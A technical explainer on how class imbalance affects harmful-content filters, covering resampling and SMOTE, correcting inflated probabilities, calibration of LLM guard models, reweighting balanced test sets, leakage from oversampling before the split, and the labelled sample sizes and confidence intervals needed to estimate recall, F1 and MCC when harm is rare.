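A developer who trains a filter on ordinary traffic may have a thousand harmless messages for every harmful one. Many developers resample the data, which means changing the class mix by repeating, generating or dropping messages. Resampling the training data changes the probabilities a filter learns and sometimes how well it ranks messages. Resampling the test data doesn't change the filter, but it changes the filter's measured precision, F1 and average precision.

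Some resampling happens before anyone trains a model. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), the builders of social media hate-speech datasets all searched for likely positives instead of sampling posts at random. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) pooled 13 such datasets, and 33% of the 83,230 tweets were hateful. If the share on social media is about 1%, as researchers commonly assume, the odds of hate in the pooled data are about 49 times the odds on social media.

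### Ways to rebalance training data

Random undersampling drops harmless items at random, often until the classes are the same size. Random oversampling repeats harmful items instead. Class weights leave the data unchanged but make errors on harmful items count more during training. A weight of 100 has much the same effect as including each harmful item 100 times.

SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new positives. For a given harmful item, it finds the nearest harmful neighbours (often five) and adds a new item at a random point on the line between the original and one of them. SMOTE works on numbers, so a developer has to convert each text into a vector first. A point halfway between the vectors for a threat and a slur may not correspond to anything a person would write.

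A developer can also ask a language model to paraphrase known harmful messages or write new ones. These are real sentences and more varied than exact copies, but they may share the style of the model that wrote them, and a filter could learn to detect that style instead of the harm. The controlled experiments below did not test synthetic text, so they can't show how often this happens.

### What happens to the probabilities

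If 100 of 10,000 messages that look alike to a filter are harmful, the right probability of harm for each message is 1%. If the developer keeps every harmful message but only 1% of the harmless ones, 100 harmful and 99 harmless messages remain, and a filter trained on them will learn a probability of about 50%.

Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive the general rule. Let $p$ be the true probability that an item is harmful, $\beta$ the share of harmless items kept, and $q$ the probability after undersampling. (These letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) A harmful item always stays in the training data, and a harmless one stays with probability $\beta$, whatever its content. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item is harmful, given that it stayed, is:

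$$q = \frac{p}{p + \beta(1-p)}$$

Multiplying out gives $qp + \beta q - \beta qp = p$. Collecting the terms with $p$ on one side gives $p(1 - q + \beta q) = \beta q$, so:

$$p = \frac{\beta q}{\beta q - q + 1}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, an output of 0.5 corresponds to $0.005/0.505$, or about 0.01. The table also shows a fully balanced dataset that originally had a prevalence of 0.1%, so $\beta = 1/999$.

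| Filter's output | True probability, $\beta$ = 0.01 | True probability, $\beta$ = 1/999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

The correction multiplies the odds by $\beta$, so $p/(1-p) = \beta \times q/(1-q)$. Repeating each harmful item $m$ times has the same effect as keeping one harmless item in $m$, so the formula also works for random oversampling with $\beta = 1/m$. It also holds for class weights if the model minimizes its weighted loss well.

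Resampling keeps the items in the same order, because a higher $q$ always means a higher $p$, but it changes the meaning of the default threshold. After complete balancing, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability equal to the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a developer who flags everything above 0.5 therefore treats one miss as just as bad as 999 false alarms, probably without knowing it.

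The table shows how large the effect is for the bell-curve filter from earlier sections. It assumes 1,000,000 messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and training that learns the probabilities perfectly with either class mix.

| Training data | Flag above | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | F1 on traffic | F1 on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 0.5 | 456 | 100 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
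| Balanced | 0.5 | 964 | 35,600 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Natural mix | 0.001 | 964 | 35,600 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Natural mix | 0.31 | 546 | 240 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Balanced | 0.998 | 546 | 240 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

With the threshold kept at 0.5, resampling raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.96 on balanced test data but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.05 on traffic, where harmful content is rare. Both changes come entirely from the threshold, so a developer could produce either one by moving the original filter's threshold, without retraining.

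### Moving the threshold instead

Real models don't learn probabilities perfectly, so resampling could still improve the ranking. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested this for logistic regression. The researchers simulated 24 scenarios with 3 to 24 predictors, training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 people, and a positive class making up 30%, 10% or 1% of the data. They ran 2,000 simulations per scenario, training models with no correction, random undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE and testing them on 100,000 new cases.

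The median ROC AUC without correction was never lower than with any of the three methods, and undersampling often reduced it. All three methods badly inflated the probabilities. The researchers measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. The formula above predicts an intercept of $\ln \beta$, which is close to what they found:

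| Events in the original data | Intercept predicted by the formula | Median intercept after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

An intercept of −4.5 means the predicted odds were about 90 times too high. Without resampling, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Shifting the resampled models' log-odds back corrected the intercept, but the models still ranked people no better than those trained without resampling.

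They also studied 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. At a threshold of 0.5, a logistic regression without resampling had a recall of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Either resampling or lowering the threshold to the share of malignant tumours in the training data raised recall to 69–75% and reduced specificity to 74–78%. But the models trained on resampled data overestimated the risk of malignancy. Using their probabilities to treat every woman above a risk threshold of 30% or more would have been worse than treating nobody, on a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary ones.

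Logistic regression with a few predictors is a simple model, and more flexible ones might respond differently. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, compared seven kinds of classifier on 73 imbalanced datasets. They tried random oversampling, SMOTE and three SMOTE variants, repeating each experiment seven times with new data splits. They tuned both the thresholds and the oversampling settings on validation data that they had not resampled. The average F1 scores were:

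| Classifier | No resampling, threshold 0.5 | No resampling, tuned threshold | Best oversampling method, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.411 |
| Support vector machine | 0.366 | not possible | 0.483 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.477 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.504 | 0.514 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.529 |

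For CatBoost, the best classifier, oversampling raised F1 by 0.085 and tuning the threshold raised it by 0.088. The two gains were also close for XGBoost and LightGBM, which like CatBoost combine many small decision trees. For the neural network, tuning the threshold gave only about half the gain from oversampling. Resampling also improved the network's ranking, raising ROC AUC from 0.67 to about 0.80. CatBoost's ROC AUC was 0.889 without resampling and no higher with it.

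Oversampling with SMOTE reduced CatBoost's average training loss by 19% on positives but raised it by 44% on negatives and by 6% overall. The model became more likely to predict positive, but no better at distinguishing positives from negatives.

Earlier studies often found larger benefits from SMOTE. Elor and Averbuch-Elor reproduced those benefits when they chose the oversampling settings that did best on the test data, as some earlier researchers had, and SMOTE and its variants beat no resampling for every classifier. Oversampling adds settings to tune, so there are more chances to find one that does well on a particular test by luck.

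Neither study used text or fine-tuned a language model. A guard built on a large pretrained model probably responds to resampling more like CatBoost than like a small neural network trained from scratch, but this is a guess.

### Repairing the probabilities

The correction formula needs no new data, but it assumes that resampling changed only the number of items in each class. SMOTE also changes what the positives look like. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the formula with random forests and gradient boosting on five datasets with between 1.9 and 70 negatives per positive. Liu measured expected calibration error (ECE). ECE groups items into bins by predicted probability, then averages the gap between each bin's mean prediction and its share of positives, weighting each bin by its number of items.

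| Training method | ECE | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.052 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.546 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.511 |

Undersampling gave the highest F1 and by far the worst probabilities. Platt scaling, which converts the model's outputs to probabilities using an S-shaped curve fitted to held-out labeled data, gave the best probabilities and the lowest F1. Liu left the threshold at 0.5 throughout, which is usually too high for the best F1 once the probabilities are accurate, so the lower F1 doesn't mean that recalibration damaged the filter.

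For gradient boosting with SMOTE, the correction formula made ECE slightly worse (0.096, up from 0.090), while isotonic regression, a more flexible curve fitted to held-out data, reduced it to 0.026. Liu attributes this to SMOTE distorting the positives. The formula may also have overshot because it corrects for the full change in class mix, while SMOTE had barely changed the boosting models' ECE (0.082 before, 0.090 after). Synthetic text from a language model also changes what harmful items look like, so teams that train on it should recalibrate on real messages instead of relying on the formula.

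On the most imbalanced dataset, undersampling raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames the size of the training sets, about 50 items, because a model trained on a random balanced sample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of class mix. The class mix alone could explain most of the error, because a model that had learned nothing from balanced data would give every item a probability of about 0.5, and with only 1.4% of items positive, its ECE would be 0.486.

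Liu's advice to prefer class weights when probabilities matter may not apply to other models either. The random forests in the experiment grew each tree until its final groups contained only one class, and weights don't change the prediction of such a group. Weights would change the probabilities that a logistic regression or a neural network produces.

Platt scaling has a weakness of its own after undersampling. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, prove that it can't correctly calibrate a model that has learned the undersampled data perfectly. The correct relationship is:

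$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\beta + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Plain Platt scaling instead makes the left-hand side a straight-line function of $q$ itself. Moving $q$ from 0.90 to 0.99 should raise the log-odds slightly more than moving it from 0.50 to 0.90, but on a straight line it raises them less than a quarter as much. This error is at the top of the range, where a filter for rare harms needs its threshold. Phelps and colleagues show that using the log-odds of $q$ as the input solves the problem for a perfect model, and for imperfect models they recommend a flexible curve on that scale. Plain Platt scaling still works for a model whose outputs are squeezed towards 0.5 in a particular way.

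Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, object to any adjustment of thresholds after training. They argue that a model trained with the wrong prevalence is likely to learn wrong associations between inputs and labels, so the correction belongs in training. Their loss function accounts for how probable the model finds each label before it sees the input. But in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, a correction after training was enough to repair the average prediction, so the case for changing the loss is probably stronger for models more complex than logistic regression.

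### When resampling helps

Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend oversampling when only weak classifiers are available or when nobody can change the threshold, for example because an old system outputs only labels. When the threshold was fixed, copying positives at random worked about as well as SMOTE for strong classifiers.

*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002), the paper that introduced the method, also compared it with moving the threshold. On a dataset of speech sounds, SMOTE combined with undersampling did better than moving the threshold over the whole ROC curve. The comparison used single decision trees, which fits the later finding that weak learners benefit from resampling.

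Very few positives can also make undersampling worthwhile, though not reliably. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that it has two opposite effects on ranking. It stretches the differences between low probabilities, by up to $1/\beta$, which makes it harder for estimation errors to swap two items. But it also leaves less training data, which makes the errors larger. Undersampling improves the ranking of items near probability $p$ if the stretching outweighs the growth in the errors:

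$$\frac{\beta}{(p + \beta(1-p))^2} > \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the errors after undersampling}}{\text{variance of the errors before}}}$$

A simulation generated 1,000 training sets of 1,000 items, with 5% positives, and estimated probabilities from the average and spread of each class. With balanced classes, 89% of test items met the condition, and the rank correlation between their estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75. The correlation hardly changed for the remaining items.

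This seems to contradict the simulations in which undersampling made logistic regression worse, including with only about 25 positives. The results may differ because the models make errors differently. The argument assumes that errors are of similar size at every probability. Logistic regression estimates log-odds, and undersampling adds the same constant to every item's log-odds, so it loses data without widening the differences between items. In one simulated setting, undersampling left about 25 positives and 25 negatives for 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression failed to converge. A developer with very few harmful examples therefore has to test whether undersampling helps their particular model.

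Another reason to resample is to save computation. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 97% of training batches of 32 messages contain no harmful message, so a neural network would spend most of its training time on harmless ones. Developers can drop many of these and use the formula to restore the probabilities afterwards.

### Are guard models calibrated?

A developer who wants to set a threshold based on how much harm a miss does needs calibrated probabilities, and the evidence on guard models is not encouraging. In 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets for *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its "safe" and "unsafe" labels, then used ECE to compare confidence with accuracy.

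WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Several of the models made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. On prompts containing jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so a high F1 does not guarantee usable probabilities.

ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful. Part of this variation probably comes from the class mix, because a guard calibrated for a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts can't also be calibrated for a set with only one kind.

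Liu, Huang and colleagues tried three ways to improve calibration without retraining, and none helped in every case. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule, reduced Llama Guard's average ECE on responses from 22.7% to 19.4% but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. They chose the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others, as a developer without labelled traffic might have to. Another method, which measures a guard's bias by giving it an empty message, helped most guards on prompts but nearly tripled MD-Judge's ECE on responses.

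Newer results are better for some models:

- *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) gives an ECE of 4.3% for a guard that outputs only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. For a guard that reasons first, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, much like the reasoning models compared with Iris Content Guard.
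- *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers but had less reliable confidence, and Qwen3Guard made far more errors with over 90% confidence.
- *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a training method meant to make guards respond to what a text means and not how it is worded. It cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but the 8-billion-parameter version still had an ECE of about 23% on one benchmark.

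A very low ECE on a benchmark does not mean a guard's probabilities are right for live traffic. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the items are harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. In live traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. The developer has to make the same correction as after undersampling, even if nobody resampled the training data.

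Measuring ECE on representative traffic avoids this problem but can make a useless filter look good. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a filter that gives every message a probability of 0.1% has an ECE of zero. Because ECE weights each bin by its number of items, the few messages near the threshold hardly affect it. Checking what share of the messages with scores of, say, 1–5% or 20–50% are truly harmful is more informative.

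### Correcting a balanced test set

As the running example showed, a balanced test set inflates precision, and with it F1 and average precision, because it leaves out most of the harmless items that could cause false alarms. If the developer dropped those items at random, reweighting can undo the damage. Write $\pi$ for the prevalence in real use and $\pi_t$ for the prevalence in the test set. Each item then counts as:

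$$w_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{\pi}{\pi_t} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{harmless}} = \frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_t}$$

Only the ratio between the weights matters for precision, F1 and average precision. For a balanced test and a prevalence of 0.1%, each harmless item counts 999 times as much as a harmful one. The running example's balanced test had 4,500 true positives, 500 misses and 50 false alarms. After reweighting, the 50 false alarms count as 49,950:

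$$\text{precision} = \frac{4{,}500}{4{,}500+49{,}950} = 0.083 \qquad F_1 = \frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+49{,}950+500} = 0.151$$

These match the values on real traffic. For average precision, the developer recalculates precision with the same weights at each harmful item's score and averages the results. Recall, the false-positive rate and ROC AUC don't change.

A developer who chooses a threshold on the test or validation set needs the weights there too. For the bell-curve filter, the best F1 on unweighted balanced data is about 0.96, at almost the same threshold that produces 35,600 false alarms per million messages. Using that threshold would repeat the mistake of balancing the training data and flagging everything above 0.5.

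Reweighting also multiplies the effect of chance. If the test had happened to contain 36 false alarms instead of 50, the estimated precision would be 0.11, and with 64 it would be 0.07. With none, it would be 1, however many false alarms the filter would raise in use.

The weights are wrong if the harmless items were not selected at random. *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data* (2025) describes a classifier that detects hate crimes in police reports. Hate crimes are rare among all reports but made up 56% of the 4,788 reports in the test set. The researchers trained the classifier on two kinds of negatives: random reports, and reports that were confirmed not to be hate crimes but often share keywords with them. If a test set mixes ordinary and confusing negatives, each kind needs its own weight, equal to one divided by the share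 of that kind kept in the test set.

Weighting can't correct for finding positives by keyword search, because hateful posts without any of the keywords never enter the dataset. A post's weight is one divided by its chance of being selected, and for these posts that chance is zero. If a filter misses them more often than it misses other hateful posts, its recall on the dataset will be higher than its true recall.

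### Copies on both sides of the split

Resampling before splitting the data into training and test sets can also invalidate the test. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete re-examined two published hate-speech detectors. Both had F1 scores above 90% on a collection of about 16,000 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. The team behind one detector had oversampled the hateful tweets before the split, so that each appeared three times. Many test tweets were therefore exact copies of training tweets.

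Arango and colleagues first reproduced the published result with the original code. They then split the data, oversampled only the training part, and reran the same model with tenfold cross-validation, which tests on a different tenth of the data each time.

| | F1, oversampled before the split | F1, oversampled after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Racist | 95.4 | 75.0 |
| Sexist | 94.6 | 75.5 |
| Neither | 93.4 | 88.3 |
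| Macro F1 | 94.5 | 79.6 |

Almost all of the loss was in the two hateful classes, the ones that had been copied. To show how much a model could gain by memorizing, Arango and colleagues calculated that, with 15% of the data in the test set, a hateful tweet has a 38% chance of appearing in both the training and test sets. They concluded that a program that only recognizes copies would catch 38% of the hateful test tweets and reach an average F1 of 66%.

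The 38% figure understates the problem because it covers all hateful tweets, including those with all three copies in the training set, while recall depends only on test items. A hateful test item has no copy in the training data only if its other two copies are also in the test set, which has a probability of about $0.15^2$, or 2%. So about 98% of hateful test items have a copy in the training data. A program that only flagged copies of hateful training tweets would have an average F1 of about 99%.

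The corrected experiment is also rare evidence about resampling on abusive text. The original team reported an F1 of about 70 without oversampling and above 90 with it. Arango and colleagues got 79.6 after the correction, which suggests that at least part of the benefit was real. But some tweets had disappeared by the time they collected the data, and nobody tested whether a different threshold would have done as well.

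The other detector had a related fault, because its developers had learned its word features from the whole labelled dataset, including the test items. Learning the features from the training data alone reduced macro F1 from 93.1 to 73.1.

Removing copies did not fix the test, because two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets. When Arango and colleagues put all of each author's tweets in either the training or the test set, the detector that had used oversampling found only 3.5% of hateful tweets. Its macro F1, now calculated over two classes, hateful and not hateful, was 34.9. It had apparently learned to recognize the authors. Limiting each author to 250 hateful tweets and adding hateful tweets from another dataset produced a better detector with half as much data. On a third dataset, F1 for hateful tweets rose from 21.6 to 62.3.

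Synthetic data can create the same leak less visibly. If a language model's paraphrase of a message is in the training set and the original is in the test set, a search for exact duplicates will miss the overlap. SMOTE can also cause this leak by creating a training item that lies between two test items. The developer has to split the data before generating new items, generate them only from the training part, and keep messages from the same author or the same original on the same side of the split.

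## How many labelled examples does a trustworthy estimate need?

A developer who draws test messages at random from live traffic avoids the distortions of a balanced test set but needs far more labels. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the developer must label about 100,000 messages to find 100 harmful ones, and only those 100 count towards recall.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the cost grows. With recall $r$ and prevalence $\pi$, the number of random labels needed for a standard error of $w$ is about:

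$$N = \frac{r(1-r)}{w^2\,\pi}$$

For a recall of 0.90 and a standard error of 3 percentage points, $N$ is 100,000. If harm becomes ten times rarer, $N$ rises tenfold. The corresponding formula for accuracy doesn't include $\pi$, so measuring accuracy takes few labelled examples however rare harm is, which may be one reason people keep reporting it.

### Intervals for recall and false alarms

Suppose a developer labels 40,000 messages and finds 40 harmful ones, of which the filter caught 20. The estimated recall is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The developer still can't tell whether the filter misses a third of harmful messages or two thirds.

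The usual textbook formula is the Wald interval, $\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)/n}$, where $\hat r$ is the estimated recall and $n$ is the number of harmful items. It works well enough here, but if the filter catches all 40 harmful items, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, gives 91% to 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compares several methods in simulations. With high recall and fewer than 50 positives, Wald intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Wilson intervals did much better, as did Agresti–Coull intervals, which add two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses to the data before applying the Wald formula.

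Anglin also calculated how many positives a 95% Agresti–Coull interval needs:

| True recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding one positive requires labelling about 1,000 randomly sampled examples. Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 points therefore takes about 145,000 labels.

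Harmless messages are plentiful, but showing that a false-positive rate is very low also takes many of them. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms among $n$ harmless messages is $(1-f)^n$, or roughly $e^{-fn}$. This falls to 5% when $fn$ is about 3, so a developer who sees no false alarms can be 95% confident that $f$ is below $3/n$ (the "rule of three"). For 3,000 harmless messages, that bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a filter with 90% recall would have a precision of only 47% on traffic where one message in a thousand is harmful. A perfect result on 3,000 harmless messages therefore doesn't show that most flags will be correct.

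These calculations treat every message as independent, but messages from one person tend to produce similar errors. Anglin adjusts for this by dividing the sample size by $1+\rho(B-1)$, where $B$ is the number of texts per person and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between people. If 100 users wrote 30 messages each and $\rho$ is 0.1, the 3,000 messages give about as much information as 770 independent ones, so the bound from the rule of three rises to about 0.4%.

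### The messages that nobody flagged

Labelling a sample of flagged messages is an efficient way to estimate precision. The filter in the running example flags 10,890 messages, 900 of them harmful. A random sample of 1,000 flagged messages would contain about 83 harmful ones, which would put precision between roughly 6.7% and 10.2%.

Recall also requires an estimate of how many harmful messages are among the 989,110 that the filter let through. The true number is 100, or about one in 9,900. A random sample of 5,000 has a 60% chance of containing none of them, in which case the developer would estimate recall at 100%. If the sample contains one, the developer would estimate 989,110/5,000, or about 198 misses, and a recall of 900/(900 + 198), or 82%. The true recall of 90% lies between these two estimates, so a sample of this size can't produce it.

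By the rule of three, if the developer finds no harmful messages in 5,000, the filter could still have missed up to about 593, and its recall could be as low as 60%. With 100,000 labels, the developer would find about ten misses, and the confidence interval for recall would run from roughly 83% to 95%, even if the 900 catches were known exactly.

### Sampling by score

The filter's scores can direct labels to where misses are likely. In stratified sampling, the developer divides messages into groups by score, samples each group separately, and scales up the results. If group $h$ has $N_h$ messages and the developer labels $n_h$ of them, each harmful message found there counts as $N_h/n_h$. Importance sampling instead gives every message its own chance of selection, usually higher for higher scores. Each labelled message then gets a weight $w_i$ equal to one divided by that chance. With $y_i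 = 1$ for harmful messages and $d_i = 1$ for flagged ones (and zero otherwise), the estimates are:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i d_i}{\sum w_i y_i} \qquad\qquad F_1 = \frac{2\sum w_i y_i d_i}{\sum w_i (y_i + d_i)}$$

For MCC, the developer adds up the weights in each cell of the confusion matrix and uses the ordinary formula.

The bell-curve version of the running example shows how much this can help. Of its 100 misses, 75 are among the 40,035 messages just below the threshold, which the filter would flag if its false-positive rate rose from 1% to 5%. The other 25 are spread over 949,075 messages with lower scores. Here are four ways to spend 5,000 labels on the unflagged messages:

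| Where the labels go | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated 100 misses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 | 141 |
| 4,000 just below the threshold, 1,000 lower | 7.5 | 156 |
| 1,300 just below the threshold, 3,700 lower | 2.5 | 93 |
| Ideal chance for each message | 4.9 | 61 |

Labelling 4,000 messages just below the threshold finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate. The 1,000 messages labelled at lower scores usually include no harmful ones, so estimated recall is about 92%. But about one time in 38 they include a harmful message, which counts as 949 misses and lowers the estimate to about 47%.

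The 1,300–3,700 split follows Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. The ideal design selects each message with a chance proportional to the square root of its probability of being harmful. This design is as precise as about 26,000 random labels, but a one-standard-error interval for recall still runs from 85% to 96%. It also needs calibrated probabilities, which many guard models don't produce.

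Marchant and Rubinstein tested an importance sampling method that updates each item's chance of selection as labels arrive. On a task of matching product records, with one match for every 1,075 non-matches, methods that favored likely matches had a mean squared error for F1 at most a tenth of random sampling's. Stratified sampling did about as badly as random sampling because it gave each group labels in proportion to its size. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends proportional allocation as a default for evaluating computer vision models, but it is a poor default for estimating recall on rare harms. In the bell-curve example, it would put only about 200 of the 5,000 labels just below the threshold.

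Pinterest uses importance sampling every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects items according to views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, using the scores narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which concentrates labels on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain scores, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

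Combining stratification with importance sampling gives some protection against bad scores. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) used importance sampling within each group to estimate overall error rates. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, while importance sampling alone was 0.92 times as efficient. On handwritten digits, however, importance sampling alone was 3.44 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combination was 2.20 times as efficient.

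No weighting can help much with harmful messages that the filter confidently scores as harmless, because the sampling method has no way to separate them from the rest of the traffic. Sampling with scores from another model that makes different mistakes might turn up more of them.

### Intervals for F1 and MCC

F1 is not a simple proportion, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to it directly. In *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) instead calculate a Wilson interval for F*, the share of harmful or flagged items that are both, and convert both ends to F1. In their example, a classifier that detects suggestions in forum posts has 77 true positives, 44 false alarms and 10 misses. Its F1 is 0.740, with an interval from 0.669 to 0.801.

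The calculation in that example does not use the 702 true negatives. For the same reason, even a very large test set can contain too few harmful examples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal distribution when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The same caution applies to a test of 100,000 messages from traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, because only about 100 of them are harmful.

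For MCC, Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, compare two methods. One applies a normal approximation to MCC itself. The other first applies Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\text{MCC}}{1-\text{MCC}}$$

Fisher's method then calculates an interval for $z$ and converts it back to MCC. In simulations with 50 items, 10% of them positive, and a true MCC of 0.8, the 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with the direct method and 94% with Fisher's. The 94% excludes the 11% of samples where Fisher's method could not produce an interval, usually because MCC was exactly 1. Both methods were close to 95% by 1,000 items, or about 100 positives. Itaya and colleagues also tested the textbook shortcut for correlations, which sets the variance of $z$ to $1/(n-3)$.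 The shortcut assumes normally distributed data, and its intervals contained the true value only 58% of the time even with 10,000 items.

An MCC estimate is no more certain than an F1 estimate when harm is rare. Suppose a filter tested on 40,000 messages catches 20 harmful ones, misses 20 and raises 20 false alarms. Both scores are about 0.50. The interval for F1 is 0.37 to 0.63 by Lam and colleagues' method, and the interval for MCC is 0.35 to 0.62 by Fisher's method.

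Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, reach the same conclusion by calculating whole distributions. They first treat every value of recall and of the true-negative rate as equally likely, then update both using the observed counts and calculate the probability of each confusion matrix that a further test could produce. For each score, they add up the probabilities of the matrices that give the same value, which yields the score's distribution. For a classifier that caught 16 of 20 positives and raised 8 false alarms on 40 negatives, the distributions of F1, MCC and balanced accuracy were all wide. Lovell and colleagues argue that the number of positives matters more than their share of the data, and that switching scores can't make up for having too few positives.

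### When two filters really differ

Running both filters on the same messages often makes a difference easier to detect, because the messages they agree on cancel out. Suppose instead that one filter catches 80 of 100 harmful messages and another catches 70 of a different 100. The 95% interval for the 10-point difference would run from about −2 to 22 points, so the better score could be luck.

On a shared set, the answer depends on how often the filters disagree:

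| Caught only by the first filter | Caught only by the second | Interval for the difference in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 3 to 17 points |
| 30 | 20 | −4 to 24 points |

If the filters were equally good, 14 disagreements would split 12 to 2, or more unevenly, only about 1.3% of the time. A split of 30 to 20 could easily happen by chance. The same method works for false alarms on harmless messages.

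Itaya and colleagues give confidence intervals for the difference in MCC between two classifiers tested on the same items. They applied the method to published results in which a new program for identifying stretches of DNA called enhancers had seemed better than an older one, EnhancerPred. The results included each program's totals but not which items both got wrong, so the researchers tried every possible overlap. The interval included zero each time. When comparing safety filters, publishing each filter's verdict on every item avoids this guesswork.

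Large differences between filters can be confirmed with fewer labelled examples than small ones. In the tests of Iris Content Guard and DeepSeek on 1,479 harmful requests, each F1 score is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way, so the 0.3-point difference between them could easily be chance. Their 32-point difference in recall at a 5% false-positive rate is too large to be chance.

### When the labels are wrong

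All of these intervals assume correct labels, but when harm is rare, even careful annotators can make enough mistakes to ruin an estimate. Suppose annotators label 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. They recognize every harmful message but wrongly label 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. The 1,000 correct positive labels are then mixed with 4,995 wrong ones, so only about one positive label in six is right. A perfect filter would flag only the 1,000 harmful messages, and its measured recall would be 17%. The running example's filter, with a true recall of 90%, would have a measured recall of about 16%, nearly the same as the perfect filter's, if its mistakes were unrelated to the annotators'.

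A filter that repeats the annotators' mistakes would score much higher, which could happen if the same annotators had labelled its training data. If it caught 900 harmful messages and also flagged 80% of the messages wrongly labelled as harmful, its measured recall would be 82%.

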